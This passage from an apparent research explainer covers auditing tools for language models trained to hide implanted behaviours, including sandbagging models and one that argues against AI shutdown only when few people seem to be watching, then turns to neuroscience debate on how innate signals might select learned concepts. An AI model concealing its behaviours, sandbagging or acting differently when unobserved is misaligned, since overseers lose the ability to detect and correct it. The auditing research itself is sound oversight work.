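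The adapter also worked on models that had learned their behaviours in other ways. On the AuditBench models, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the adapter's lead may be about one point rather than six. The adapter was more impressive at getting models to describe their behaviours. It produced at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models, even though all of them had been trained not to admit to those behaviours.

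A very small addition to a model can produce part of this effect. In a smaller model, adding one fixed list of numbers to the activity of a single layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.4. The researchers infer that the models already contain information about their own behaviour and that the adapter mainly brings it out.

The results were weaker for objectives than for habits. The researchers tried the adapter on a copy of Marks and colleagues' model, which had 52 separate habits that served one goal. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of the habits, including the one involving chocolate, compared with 2 without it. Its reports never mentioned the goal of pleasing reward models, so an auditor would not have learned the reason for the habits.

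False reports are common too. When the researchers attached the adapter to the original model, its answers often falsely reported behaviours that had appeared only in the adapter's training. They also tested two models that deliberately underperform (sandbaggers), which ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers reported some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't sandbag. If one model in ten were a sandbagger, a single such report would be correct only about 19% of the time.

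Repeated questioning can help distinguish a model's real goals from invented ones. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), the researchers warn their AI auditor that a model with no hidden behaviour will still invent a goal if instructed to claim one. They advise the auditor to look for consistency, since invented goals tend to be vague and to change between answers.

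A developer usually wants to know about the model she started with, not just what fine-tuning added. Shenoy and colleagues tested both cases with two behaviours from AuditBench. Answers described the behaviours correctly 22% and 26% of the time when fine-tuning added them after the adapter's training, but 8% and 10% of the time when the starting model already had them.

### Are implanted objectives a fair test?

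Implanted objectives may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals. They fed both versions random text from the web, averaged the difference in activity over the first five words or word pieces, and translated this difference into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, one result was "Culinary", although the web text was unrelated to cakes. An AI investigator given such clues did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the model. It did over thirty times better on the details.

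The trace mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data. They suspect the trace comes from training on examples that all share one theme. A value that formed gradually over long and varied training might leave no such trace, and the developer would have no closely matching earlier version of the network to compare it with.

Fine-tuning can also make a model harder to read. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models with implanted quirks. A simple forerunner of the Jacobian lens found the quirk more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The paper also repeated the fine-tuning of a different set of 80 models with a gentler method. The models whose general abilities improved most also tended to become easier to read with this tool. Success rates on implanted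 objectives could therefore be higher or lower than those on natural ones.

A control model helps to separate signs of a hidden behaviour from side effects of training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) pairs each of five misbehaving models with a control trained on the same questions but with well-behaved answers. One of the five argues against shutting down AI systems, but only when its instructions suggest few people are watching. If a tool flags the same thing in a model and its control, the flag is not caused by the behaviour.

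### Measuring preferences

Values that nobody implanted call for a different approach. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They then looked for a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that would explain the choices. Each outcome gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

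P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average of 1.0, y has 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

If a model's choices were random, no set of utilities would predict its new choices. The predictions became more accurate as the models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity. The labels for these probes came from the models' own choices, so no person had to judge which outcome was better.

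Some of the preferences were disturbing. The utilities of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the model may deny this preference if asked directly. A developer who relied on its stated values would have missed the preference.

But a model that answers forced choices consistently may not act on the same preferences elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility just over 60% of the time, so the utilities don't explain many of the answers. The researchers also asked each forced-choice question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, which can hide instability, since a model that always picked the first option would appear perfectly indifferent. The probes show that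 the model's activity contains information about the utilities, but only an intervention could show that its choices depend on that information.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 often argued against its own preference. The researchers first established which of two outcomes the model preferred, for example better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then wrote the beginning of its answer so that it favoured the other one. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the Jacobian lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had ranked lower. When the researchers started its answer with a factual error or an obviously mistaken claim about someone else's preferences, it argued for the error only 3% of the time. They interpret "BUT" as an unspoken objection. Whether or not they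 are right, the preference was still detectable while something else determined what the model wrote.

### How much remains inaccessible

A probe can't be more reliable than its labels. People can label pictures of trees, but they can't reliably label a plan as honest or harmful if it is too complicated for them to follow, and those are the plans a designer would most want a probe to classify. This problem is central to research on eliciting latent knowledge, which is about getting a model to report what it knows. An introspection adapter has a similar problem, because it has to generalise from behaviours that researchers have thought of and described.

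Unpredictable addresses also remain a practical problem, because every new network needs new tools. The probe with weights (0.25, −0.25, −0.25) gives 1 for the oak in the network it was made for, but −1.5 in the network whose units are ordered C, A, B. Researchers have to recompute the Jacobian lens for each model. An introspection adapter works only on models derived from one starting model, and making an adapter for a different starting model requires a new collection of fine-tuned copies.

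Nothing in this section refutes Turner's argument, which concerns detectors that exist before learning starts. Gradient routing is still the main exception. After training, the programmer can read many concepts that people know how to label. She can sometimes detect a value, but her tools miss many values and produce false positives.

After training, however, the agent already has its values. To influence them, the programmer would need to fit a readout while the values are still forming and connect it to the reward, or take a circuit from one trained agent and use it to train the next. A brain has no programmer, so if it uses such readouts, it has to fit them as it learns, with labels from some innate signal.

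## Whether the genome is really cut off from learned concepts

Turner's comparison between a genome and a programmer depends on the biological claim that people's concepts form in the cortex, and that its fine wiring is as unpredictable before birth as a neural network's weights are before training. If genes laid down a concept of "family" in the same cells of every brain, evolution would not have faced the information inaccessibility problem, and AI designers could learn little from the fact that people love their families. Researchers who study brains and behaviour disagree about how much of the claim is true.

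### The case for learning from scratch

The idea that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit goes back to Vernon Mountcastle. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, points out that the areas for sight and hearing have much the same wiring, apart from some local differences. This resemblance makes sense if both areas run the same learning process on different input. But it is weak evidence about what either area contains at birth, because things with the same structure can start with different contents, just as memory cards of the same model can be sold blank or with maps already on them.

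Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested how much the function of a patch of cortex depends on its input. In newborn ferrets, they redirected nerve fibres from the eye into the relay station that normally passes sound on to the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex then came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In later tests, the animals responded to lights that only this pathway could register as seen rather than heard. So the genome had not restricted that patch to hearing. But the cells were arranged less regularly than in a normal visual cortex, which suggests that some of the area's original structure had survived. The experiments also concern features such as the angle of a line, which are far simpler than the concept of "friend".

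A third argument compares the size of the genome with the number of connections in the brain. Zador estimates that a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over a thousand synapses each, or roughly 10¹⁴ connections. To name the neuron at the far end of one connection takes

log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits

so a complete list would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has three billion letters and can hold at most about one gigabyte, or 8 × 10⁹ bits. The list would be more than 400,000 times too long, even if every letter of the genome served only to wire the brain. (Zador puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more, slightly above what his figures give.) He calls this the genomic bottleneck. The worm *C. elegans* has no such problem. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and the same calculation gives some seven kilobytes. Its wiring is in fact largely the same from one worm to the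 next.

The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A short rule can produce a lot of orderly wiring, so the connections that the genome doesn't list don't all have to be learned. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire a brain of any size.

A detector for thoughts of death would be hard to build in because nobody could say before birth which cells it should take input from. The genome has enough room for the list. If the detector needed input from 10,000 particular cells, listing them at 37 bits each would take 46 kilobytes, a tiny part of the genome.

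Zador himself argues that most animal behaviour is innate rather than learned from scratch, since a colt walks within hours and spiders hunt as soon as they are born. He imagines two species that perform equally well as adults. One reaches 98% of its adult performance at birth, while the other starts at 50% and needs a month of learning. The first would outcompete the second, because more of its young survive that month. A follow-up, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), treats the genome as a lossy compression of the brain's wiring, and suggests that this compression favours simple circuits that the brain can reuse. That would be as consistent with a general learning machine as with a set of instincts.

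Most of Zador's examples don't require the genome to locate anything the animal has learned. One shows the division of labour Turner has in mind between genome and learning. When rat pups leave the nest for the first time, cells in the hippocampus immediately begin to act as a map, each firing in a particular place. The tendency to form such a map is innate, but the map's contents are learned, and they change whenever the rat enters a new environment. The genome can therefore ensure that a rat will have place cells without specifying which cell represents which place.

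The last piece of evidence comes from counting kinds of cells. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice. They sorted the nuclei into 4,998 clusters, splitting each cluster until the resulting groups could no longer be told apart by at least three marker genes. They then mapped 1,937 of the clusters to locations in the brain. The midbrain had the greatest variety, followed by the hypothalamus and by the pons and medulla, which are parts of the brainstem.

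The Asterisk essay, like Chen and Macosko, takes such variety in the deeper regions as support for Byrnes's two-part brain. The pattern fits, but it has other possible explanations. A disproportionate number of the genes that best distinguished the clusters were genes for neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons use to signal to each other. Some of the variety may therefore reflect chemical signalling more than the number of separate circuits. The mice were also adults, and the atlas records cell types, not connections. Two areas built from the same few cell types could still differ greatly in how much experience shapes their wiring.

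### Do innate motives need innate concepts?

Turner (2022) accepts that the genome specifies some reward circuits but holds that it has no access to the concepts a person learns. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argued that motives and concepts must evolve together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* lists them among the advocates of massive modularity, the view that the mind consists of many specialised parts, typically with their own innate concepts.

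Their argument starts from David Hume's point that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". An infant is something to care for to one animal, food to another, a home to a parasite and an obstacle to a fourth creature. None of them could learn what the infant is worth to them just by observing it, so something in each animal has to supply the value. To survive, an animal also needs different standards for different things, such as flavour for food and kindness for friends.

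Tooby and colleagues then extend their argument from innate values to innate concepts, because a value has to apply to something. For natural selection to make animals avoid snakes, it has to build in some way of recognising them, which Tooby and colleagues count as a sketchy snake concept. By the same reasoning, jealousy requires an innate way to pick out a sexual rival. They also point out that children in American cities often come to fear snakes, spiders and the dark, but rarely develop a fear of cars, stoves or stairs, even though these do injure people there.

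Much of this is compatible with Turner's view. He accepts innate detectors that read the senses, and one for thin, winding, moving things would qualify. A commenter on his essay thought the genome might supply even less. On a newer account, people pay extra visual attention to snake-like shapes, and come to fear them more easily simply because they notice them more. This would not require an innate link between snakes and fear.

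Tooby and colleagues also allow the innate part to be very small. Their "minimal sufficient specification" is the least machinery that reliably tags the right things at some point in development. In principle, sexual attraction might need only one sensory cue that separates males from females, plus a setting for which of the two to prefer. A richer concept can then grow around the cue, but the cue itself doesn't locate the adult's concept of a man or a woman. The argument therefore gives good reason to think that something innate directs each basic motive towards its object, but it doesn't show that the genome can still locate the concept once it has grown.

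The concept of a "sexual rival" is a harder case for Turner. No shape or smell identifies a rival, because who counts as one depends on who is attracted to whom. If jealousy is an adaptation, there must be some route from the genes to that concept, but the argument does not show what the innate part responds to.

Tooby and colleagues agree that the number of innate values people need is also an open question. They propose adding a value to the list only when a behaviour can't be derived from the values already there. For instance, people need no separate drive to walk, since walking gets them to other things they want. By this test, Turner's leading example, the fear of death, may not need a detector, because someone who wants to see her children grow up already has a reason to avoid dying. Byrnes doubts that people have an innate fear of death.

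### What heritability leaves open

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected in October 2022 that Turner and Pope's theory comes close to a blank-slate view of human values, and that research on twins contradicts it. Identical twins share virtually all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary between people. If a trait is more alike in identical pairs, researchers put the difference down to genes. The simplest estimate of heritability, the share of the variation between people that goes with genetic differences, is

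h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where r is the correlation between twins. If scores for religiousness correlated at 0.60 in identical pairs and 0.35 in fraternal pairs, the heritability would be 0.5. Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and growing up in the same family typically made little difference. Political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too, he says.

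He adds that if genes set up a simple reward system before birth and everything else came from experience, heritability should fall as people grow older. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

Byrnes wasn't surprised by the rise, because people with different innate rewards will be drawn to different friends, books and places, but need time to find them. He gives the example of Alice, whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. As a sheltered child, she can't hold these ideas because she never encounters them. By adulthood, she has probably encountered and adopted them. Her genes have then influenced her politics without any circuit that detects thoughts about authority.

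A heritability of 0.5 for religiousness also doesn't show how genes affect it. The twins' scores would look the same whether some people had genes for a circuit that recognised thoughts about God or genes that made music, ritual and company more soothing. Pope's own rough guess was that genes explain about half the variation in any given trait, including values. So the twin studies are strong evidence that genes influence values, which he and Turner don't deny.

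Byrnes's account suggests how a small innate system could produce many heritable tastes. He lists things he likes, including a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and a neighbour, and says he could add 5,000 more. Nobody supposes that each of these has its own gene. Genes that affect the sense of taste help to explain why he likes the chocolate, and a first kiss by the river would have made him a little fonder of the river. He guesses that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions. These are only guesses, but they help to explain how a small genetic difference in the reward circuits could affect many of the things an adult likes.

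Miller also objected that if genes can't shape a concept because they can't scan the finished brain for it, they shouldn't be able to build a spine or a retina either, since they can't scan those. Pope replied that the difficulty lies in connecting a fixed circuit to a learned world model. A spine forms in much the same way in every embryo, so its position is predictable enough for nerves and muscles to attach to it. But a concept such as "colleague" depends on whom a person happens to meet and what she learns about them.

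Miller also cites brain-imaging studies in which genetic differences affect connections throughout the cortex, not just in the deeper regions. These results are a serious problem for the claim that the cortex is random at every scale, which Byrnes doesn't make. He thinks its large-scale wiring is mostly or entirely innate and biases particular areas towards learning particular kinds of pattern. Only the fine connections within an area would have to start out random.

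### Older circuits and signals from the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that Turner overlooked most of evolutionary history. Animals were finding food, escaping danger and mating long before any of them had a cortex. Circuits for these purposes already existed when the cortex evolved, so the genome only had to connect the cortex to them, rather than locate "food" or "danger" in what the cortex learned. Kulveit believes that it did so largely through interoception, the brain's sense of the state of the body.

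In Kulveit's account of fear, an old circuit reacts to a sudden lunge, and the body releases stress hormones. The cortex receives signals about this change in the body and learns to predict them. To predict them well, it needs concepts that help it anticipate the change, such as "a stranger with a knife". Soon the mere thought of the stranger triggers the old reaction, and the person plans to avoid him. Kulveit draws on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its own input. In his version, the genome can fix a prediction such as "not hungry", and the animal then acts to make it come true. He argues that because the cortex forms many of its concepts partly to predict signals from the body, those concepts are connected to the old circuits from the start, and little remains to be connected later.

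Kulveit said anyone can check this by imagining a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing how their own body responds. Turner agreed that discussing the older circuits would have strengthened his essay, but he asked how anyone knows that the genome can reach abstract concepts this way.

The thought experiment doesn't answer him, because it shows that a learned thought can set off an innate reaction but not that the genome influenced which thought does so. A woman who nearly drowned as a girl may tense up at the word "lake". Her genes determined the reaction and the pathway that signals it to the cortex, but she learned to associate it with lakes from experience. Signals from the body are also ambiguous, since a heart can race from fear, attraction or climbing the stairs.

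In an earlier exchange, Turner said he didn't see how bodily signals would make it easier to produce love for one's family. He added that family is not a very inaccessible concept, because some relatives are usually close enough to see or hear.

Still, Kulveit's point weakens the comparison with the programmer. Turner's examples of innate access come from the outer senses, such as a face detector attached to the eye. If Kulveit is right, the genome also has fixed connections to signals like hunger, which already summarize a lot of older computation. A programmer who starts with random weights and a camera has no such signals unless she builds them.

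### Testing for a gene that changes one attitude

One commenter suggested looking for a gene that changes only its carriers' attitude to power, which would avoid the question of mechanism, but admitted that it would be difficult to show that the effect was isolated. The genetics is discouraging because, according to Miller, many variants with tiny effects influence each trait, and each gene influences many traits.

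Even a clear result from the proposed test could be misleading, because the test would measure how precisely genes can influence an attitude, not whether they do it through a detector for the relevant concept. Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows, some with longer, more complex tunnels. Pups raised by a mother of the other species still grow up to dig like their biological parents. Genes evidently control this behaviour quite precisely, but a mouse doesn't need a concept of a long tunnel to dig one. A stronger urge to keep digging might be enough. A gene that affected only ambition could likewise work through something simple, such as how pleasant it feels when other people give way.

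Lehrman's warning from the case of the pecking chicks, that the word "innate" can end an inquiry too early, applies to people too. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal when one ends in arrowheads that point outwards and the other in arrowheads that point inwards. It was the philosopher Jerry Fodor's favourite example of perception that knowledge can't correct, but it may still be learned. Segall and colleagues tested people in 16 societies in the 1960s. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. The researchers suspected that the illusion comes from growing up among right-angled corners.

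Miller makes the same complaint about the word "learned". He says that people who classified jealousy as learned stopped asking what it is for and failed to notice how it differs between men and women.

Tooby and colleagues also use "innate" differently from Turner. They call a trait innate if it develops reliably across the species' normal range of environments, even if it appears late and needs experience. Edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex would qualify, though Turner counts them as learned. By Tooby and colleagues' definition, a concept of "mother" could be both innate and learned, and the genome might still encode no circuit that detects it.

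### How much of the premise survives

Turner's argument only requires a concept's location to be unpredictable at the scale where a fixed circuit would have to connect to it. It doesn't require the cortex to start out blank, which none of this evidence establishes. Byrnes thinks most people probably store the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within the same millimetre, but he finds it implausible that they all use the same neurons. Cultures have different ideas of death, and a small child may not have the concept yet. A cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, so a nerve fibre that reached the right millimetre would also pick up a lot of activity unrelated to death.

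If large-scale wiring reliably sends information about people to one brain area, an innate circuit could still use that area's overall activity to detect something as broad as "this involves a person".

The premise is therefore strongest for narrow concepts that people learn late, such as "colleague" or "getting scammed", and weakest for broad concepts associated with a particular sight, region of the cortex or state of the body. "Family" lies somewhere in between, because children can see, hear and smell their relatives from birth, but adults may worry about relatives who are on another continent.

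## How a simple innate signal could select a learned concept

Cannell's answer to Turner is a process he calls proxy matching. A genome can't build a detector for "mother" into a chick that hasn't learned the concept, but it can build a crude detector for large things that move nearby. In an ordinary nest, this detector fires mostly when the mother is there, and so does the pattern of activity that the chick's brain is starting to use for her. If the brain connects its innate circuits for following to the learned pattern that best matches the detector's firing, the chick will follow its mother, even though its genes don't specify where in its brain the concept of her is.

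Cannell gave his definition in a comment on *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. The genome specifies a simple circuit whose activity correlates with that of a learned circuit during a critical phase of learning. The correlation identifies the learned circuit, which then gradually replaces the innate one. The innate proxy can be far simpler than the target concept because it only has to distinguish that concept from competing ones during this phase, when the concept itself is still simple.

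Cannell had described the idea earlier, while discussing sexual attraction with Byrnes under *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*, Byrnes's essay on whether reinforcement learning (RL) trains the brain's sensory areas. What people find attractive in a body depends on symmetry, proportions and much else, and Cannell thought only a deep network could compute it. The shortest genetic instruction would be a list of the right neurons in the visual cortex, but he agreed with Byrnes that their positions vary too much for this to work. He suggested that those neurons could instead be identified because they fire at the same time as simple detectors for human outlines and symmetry. He added that the cortex tends to group neurons with related meanings, so the search would only have to find the right cluster.

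### Learning to predict an innate signal

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives an example of what such a mechanism has to explain. A scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. The shame comes largely from innate circuits, which have no representation of "scientist" or "colleague". Byrnes points out that anyone who says the brain learns the connection must also explain where it gets the right answers to learn from. In his account, the innate circuits supply them.

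Let P be an innate signal, which is 1 when the circuit fires and 0 when it doesn't. Let h be the list of activities in some part of the learned world model. A readout with weights w predicts P from h, and corrects itself after each moment:

prediction = w·h

w ← w + α · (P − prediction) · h

where α sets how fast it learns. This closely resembles fitting a linear probe, with P in place of the programmer's labels. Suppose the mother is in view, P is 1 and the prediction is only 0.2. The error of 0.8 strengthens the connection from every unit that is active at that moment and leaves the other connections alone. A unit that is active all day gains weight now but loses it again whenever P is silent. A unit that is active mainly when the mother is there keeps most of what it gains.

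Byrnes calls a readout of this kind a Thought Assessor. According to Asterisk, he thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of them, each learning to predict a different innate signal. One might predict goosebumps, another crying, and another an escape from a predator. Another predicts how rewarding a thought is overall. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre in the brain. This suggests that a brain can train many readouts separately, though it doesn't show that any of them picks out a concept.

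This arrangement avoids the problem of unpredictable addresses because only the weights depend on where the concept is. The detector takes its input from the senses, whose location is fixed. Its signal reaches the readout along an innate connection, and the readout's output leaves along another. If the chick's brain had stored "mother" in different cells, learning would have produced different weights but much the same output. The genome has to direct a broad bundle of fibres from the right region of the cortex to the readout, but it doesn't have to specify individual cells. Other innate circuits can then use the output like any signal from the senses, for instance as a reward for staying close. Turner's narrow conclusion still holds, since the detector for "mother" is learned and only the signal that trains it is innate.

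A readout, unlike a face detector attached to the eye, could also respond when a father at the office worries about his baby, if thinking about the baby activates some of the same units as seeing it.

However, this response is an error when judged against P. No baby is in view, so P is inactive and the learning rule lowers the weights. A comment under Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes a similar effect. If someone's brain has come to treat exercise bikes as weak evidence of physiological arousal, repeated encounters with bikes in which nothing goes wrong would presumably erase the link. A readout that kept learning indefinitely might lose its response to an absent baby in the same way. One remedy is to set α to zero after a critical period, as Byrnes does in a sketch of how a gosling's brain might learn to recognise its mother.

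### Where each step might happen

Cannell suggested that the crude detectors might be in the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that does simple visual processing and helps direct the eyes. An adult's circuit for judging attractiveness would need information about learned concepts, so he inferred that as the animal grows up, the circuit's inputs must shift from the primary visual cortex to the inferotemporal cortex, which represents whole objects.

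Byrnes agreed with the general idea but assigned the steps to different places:

1. The superior colliculus computes whether the scene fits the proxy, from visual signals that at least partly bypass the cortex.
2. The result travels indirectly to a part of the amygdala, where it serves as the label.
3. That part of the amygdala learns to predict the label from high-level visual information, especially from the inferotemporal cortex.
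4. The signals from the colliculus and the amygdala both go to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where they may reach the very same neurons that trigger an innate reaction.

In this version, no component has to change its inputs, because the detector and the learned part are separate from the start. Byrnes added two optional features. The amygdala could stop learning after a critical period, and the colliculus could lose influence over the reaction as the animal ages.

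Cannell accepted this as a straightforward way to implement the matching, but asked why the detector couldn't be in the amygdala too. Byrnes replied that visual signals pass through at least one stage that mixes them at random before they reach the amygdala. A learner can cope with that because it finds its own connections, but a fixed detector would work only if it were determined in advance which fibre carries which signal. This is Turner's argument applied to the wiring between two parts of one brain. Byrnes also thought the two tasks call for different tissue, since a fixed detector has nothing to adjust, while a learner generally does better with more connections to adjust.

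These are arguments from general principles, and Byrnes offered the amygdala as only one of several possible sites. He guessed, with low confidence, that the amygdala learns something like a two-layer network, which could capture more than a weighted sum.

They differed more on whether the learned concept has to replace the detector. Cannell thought it must, because the concept should be strictly better once the brain has it. Byrnes left this open, and one of his other sketches keeps both signals. His example is the fear small children often feel when an unfamiliar adult comes close. He imagines that an innate detector for adults triggers fear by default, but that the brainstem also monitors the Thought Assessors and suppresses the fear if they predict comfort and affection. The detector keeps working, and learning only adds exceptions. Keeping the detector may also be safer, because the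 learned concept is better only if the readout found the right one. A chick that had replaced its detector with the wrong concept would have no other signal to correct the mistake.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a chick's brain records 1,000 moments during its critical period. The innate proxy P is meant to select "mother". The mother is in view in 300 of these moments, another adult bird is in view without the mother in 100, and no adult bird is in view in the remaining 600.

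| What is in view | Moments | P fires | P is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Another adult bird, but not the mother | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| No adult bird | 600 | 15 | 585 |

The concept "mother" agrees with P when she is present and P fires, or when she is absent and P is silent, which happens 270 + 80 + 585 = 935 times. "Any adult bird" agrees with P 270 + 20 + 585 = 875 times. If the brain picks the concept that agrees with P most often, it picks "mother", even though the detector missed her 30 times and raised 35 false alarms.

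The two concepts give different answers only in the 100 moments with another adult bird. P was silent in 80 of these, which favours "mother", and fired in 20, which favours "any adult bird". The difference, 60, is the gap between 935 and 875. So a proxy can select the target without being very accurate overall, as long as it agrees with the target more often than with the rival in the moments when the two differ. If no other adult had ever come into view while the mother was away, the two concepts would have given the same answer at every moment, and even a perfect proxy couldn't have separated them.

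A fitted readout doesn't strictly choose a single concept. If h contains one unit for "mother" and one for "any adult bird", each 1 or 0, the weights with the smallest squared error give

prediction = 0.025 + 0.175 · (any adult bird) + 0.7 · (mother)

The prediction matches the rate at which P fired in each case: 0.9 for the mother, 0.2 for another adult and 0.025 for no adult. Most of the weight is on "mother", but some is on "another adult". An innate circuit that reacts whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5 would respond only to the mother. It would also respond in the 30 moments when the detector missed her, so the readout can be more accurate than the signal that trained it.

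If the chick's brain also has a unit for "large moving thing", which is what the detector responds to, that unit will agree with P almost every time. It differs from "mother" in the 30 moments when she sat too still to set off the detector and the 35 when something else, such as a passing cow, set it off. In practically all of these 65 moments, P matches "large moving thing". The fitted readout will therefore put nearly all its weight on that unit and almost none on "mother". It will predict the detector almost perfectly, but it will identify the mother no better than the detector does.

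More experience doesn't help, because P will keep matching its own feature over the next thousand moments. A better detector doesn't change the result either. If P made only 10 errors, "large moving thing" would still beat "mother", by 10 instead of 65.

### The condition for selecting the target

With enough data and flexibility, a readout's output approaches the probability that P fires given everything in h. Errors in P that can't be predicted from h average out and do no harm. But if h encodes that a cow is passing, the readout can learn to predict the false alarm. So the method selects the target only if the readout can't extract the detector's own feature from h, or if something still biases the readout toward the target.

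Suppose the brain implements this preference by adding a fixed handicap to the error count for "large moving thing", then chooses the concept with the fewest errors. After 1,000 moments, "mother" wins if the handicap exceeds 65 errors. After 2,000 moments, at the same rates, the handicap must exceed 130. A handicap of 100 would therefore be enough after 1,000 moments but not after 2,000. A fixed preference has less influence as evidence accumulates, which is another reason to end the critical period early. But the critical period can't be too short either. After ten moments, the expected lead of "mother" over "any adult bird" is less than one error, so chance could easily decide between them. A more accurate proxy does help, because it lowers the handicap needed.

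In Byrnes's anatomy, the readout might not have access to the detector's feature, since the detector works with signals from the eye while the readout gets mostly high-level information. But size and movement are useful for predicting what will happen next, so a good world model may well represent them too.

Cannell instead proposed using the cortex's own model of what things look like. He asked Byrnes to imagine training a cat detector on pictures labelled by a crude program, where 20% of the pictures show cats. He doubted that an ordinary classifier could improve much on such poor labels. Under his proposal, the readout would accept an image only if it resembled those that the crude program had labelled as cats and also lay close to the range of images the cortex's model had learned from them. It could then reject a stuffed animal that the crude program would label as a cat, even if no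 stuffed animals had appeared in training.

That would help with lookalikes the animal hasn't met. It would help less with dogs if they had often appeared during training and the crude program had labelled them cats, because dogs would then be part of the learned range. The same is true of the cow near the nest. A cortex biased towards tight clusters might still favour "mother" over "large moving thing", since her appearances resemble one another more closely than a bird resembles a cow. Cannell's remedy would then work like the handicap in the example. Nobody in the exchange estimated how strong this bias is in a real brain, or whether it outweighs the detector's advantage.

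Even if the condition holds, the selected concept depends on the surroundings. If a person had reared the chick and its mother had never appeared, the most successful concept would have been that person, and imprinting experiments have produced such mistakes. One reader objected that Cannell hadn't shown that the genome reliably locates learned concepts. Cannell replied that the process is reasonably reliable only when the early environment is normal enough, and that his hypothesis predicts the failures seen elsewhere.

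### Two uses for an innate proxy

A commenter on Turner's essay distinguished two ways a proxy could influence what an animal wants. It might ground a concept by connecting a learned pattern to innate circuits, which can then respond to it. Or it might only deliver reward, in which case the animal learns whatever concepts and habits bring more reward, and its values develop from these. The commenter expected both to happen and thought Turner and Pope were mainly exploring the reward role.

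The child with the cinnamon buns illustrates the reward role. Sugar triggered the reward, and in time she became attached to the bakery. But her brain has no innate line for "bakery", so no innate circuit can respond to the thought of it as such. Grounding would provide such a line. A gosling with a grounded concept of "mother" could follow her when she walks away, call when she is missing and calm down when she returns, all through innate reactions to one signal, without having to learn each behavior from reward. When someone compared imprinting to an open slot for a mother rather than to reward and punishment, Cannell agreed that matching needn't directly affect the learned part of the brain.

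One signal can play both roles. In Byrnes's sketch, the readout for "mother" also contributes to a reward for being near her and for planning to get near her. The reward then depends on something the animal has learned, which creates a risk that Byrnes discusses in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*. If a reward for beautiful ocean views also trained the visual system, the animal would learn to see every scene as a beautiful ocean view. In a better example he gave later, a student enjoys opening a report card full of top grades, which only the cortex can read. If the same reward trained her reading, she could come to see top grades on every report. Byrnes therefore thinks the parts of the brain that interpret the world should learn by prediction, while reward trains the choice of thoughts and actions.

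Cannell didn't regard this as a fundamental problem, because programs that play Atari games learn well when the score trains the whole network, including its visual layers. Byrnes replied that the score comes from outside the network and that a deluded player who falls into a snake pit can start again, whereas an animal gets one life and often has to produce its own reward. Byrnes's reply is convincing for a grounded signal, because nothing outside the brain supplies a correct score for "mother" once the detector has stopped training the readout.

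Both roles assume that the target concept would form without the proxy. Another commenter suggested that the proxy might come first and help the concept form. If an innate detector made an infant look at faces for longer, the infant's cortex would get more practice with faces and might form the concept sooner. This would make matching easier, because the concept would be well developed by the time the readout had to find it.

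### What could the proxy for being cheated be?

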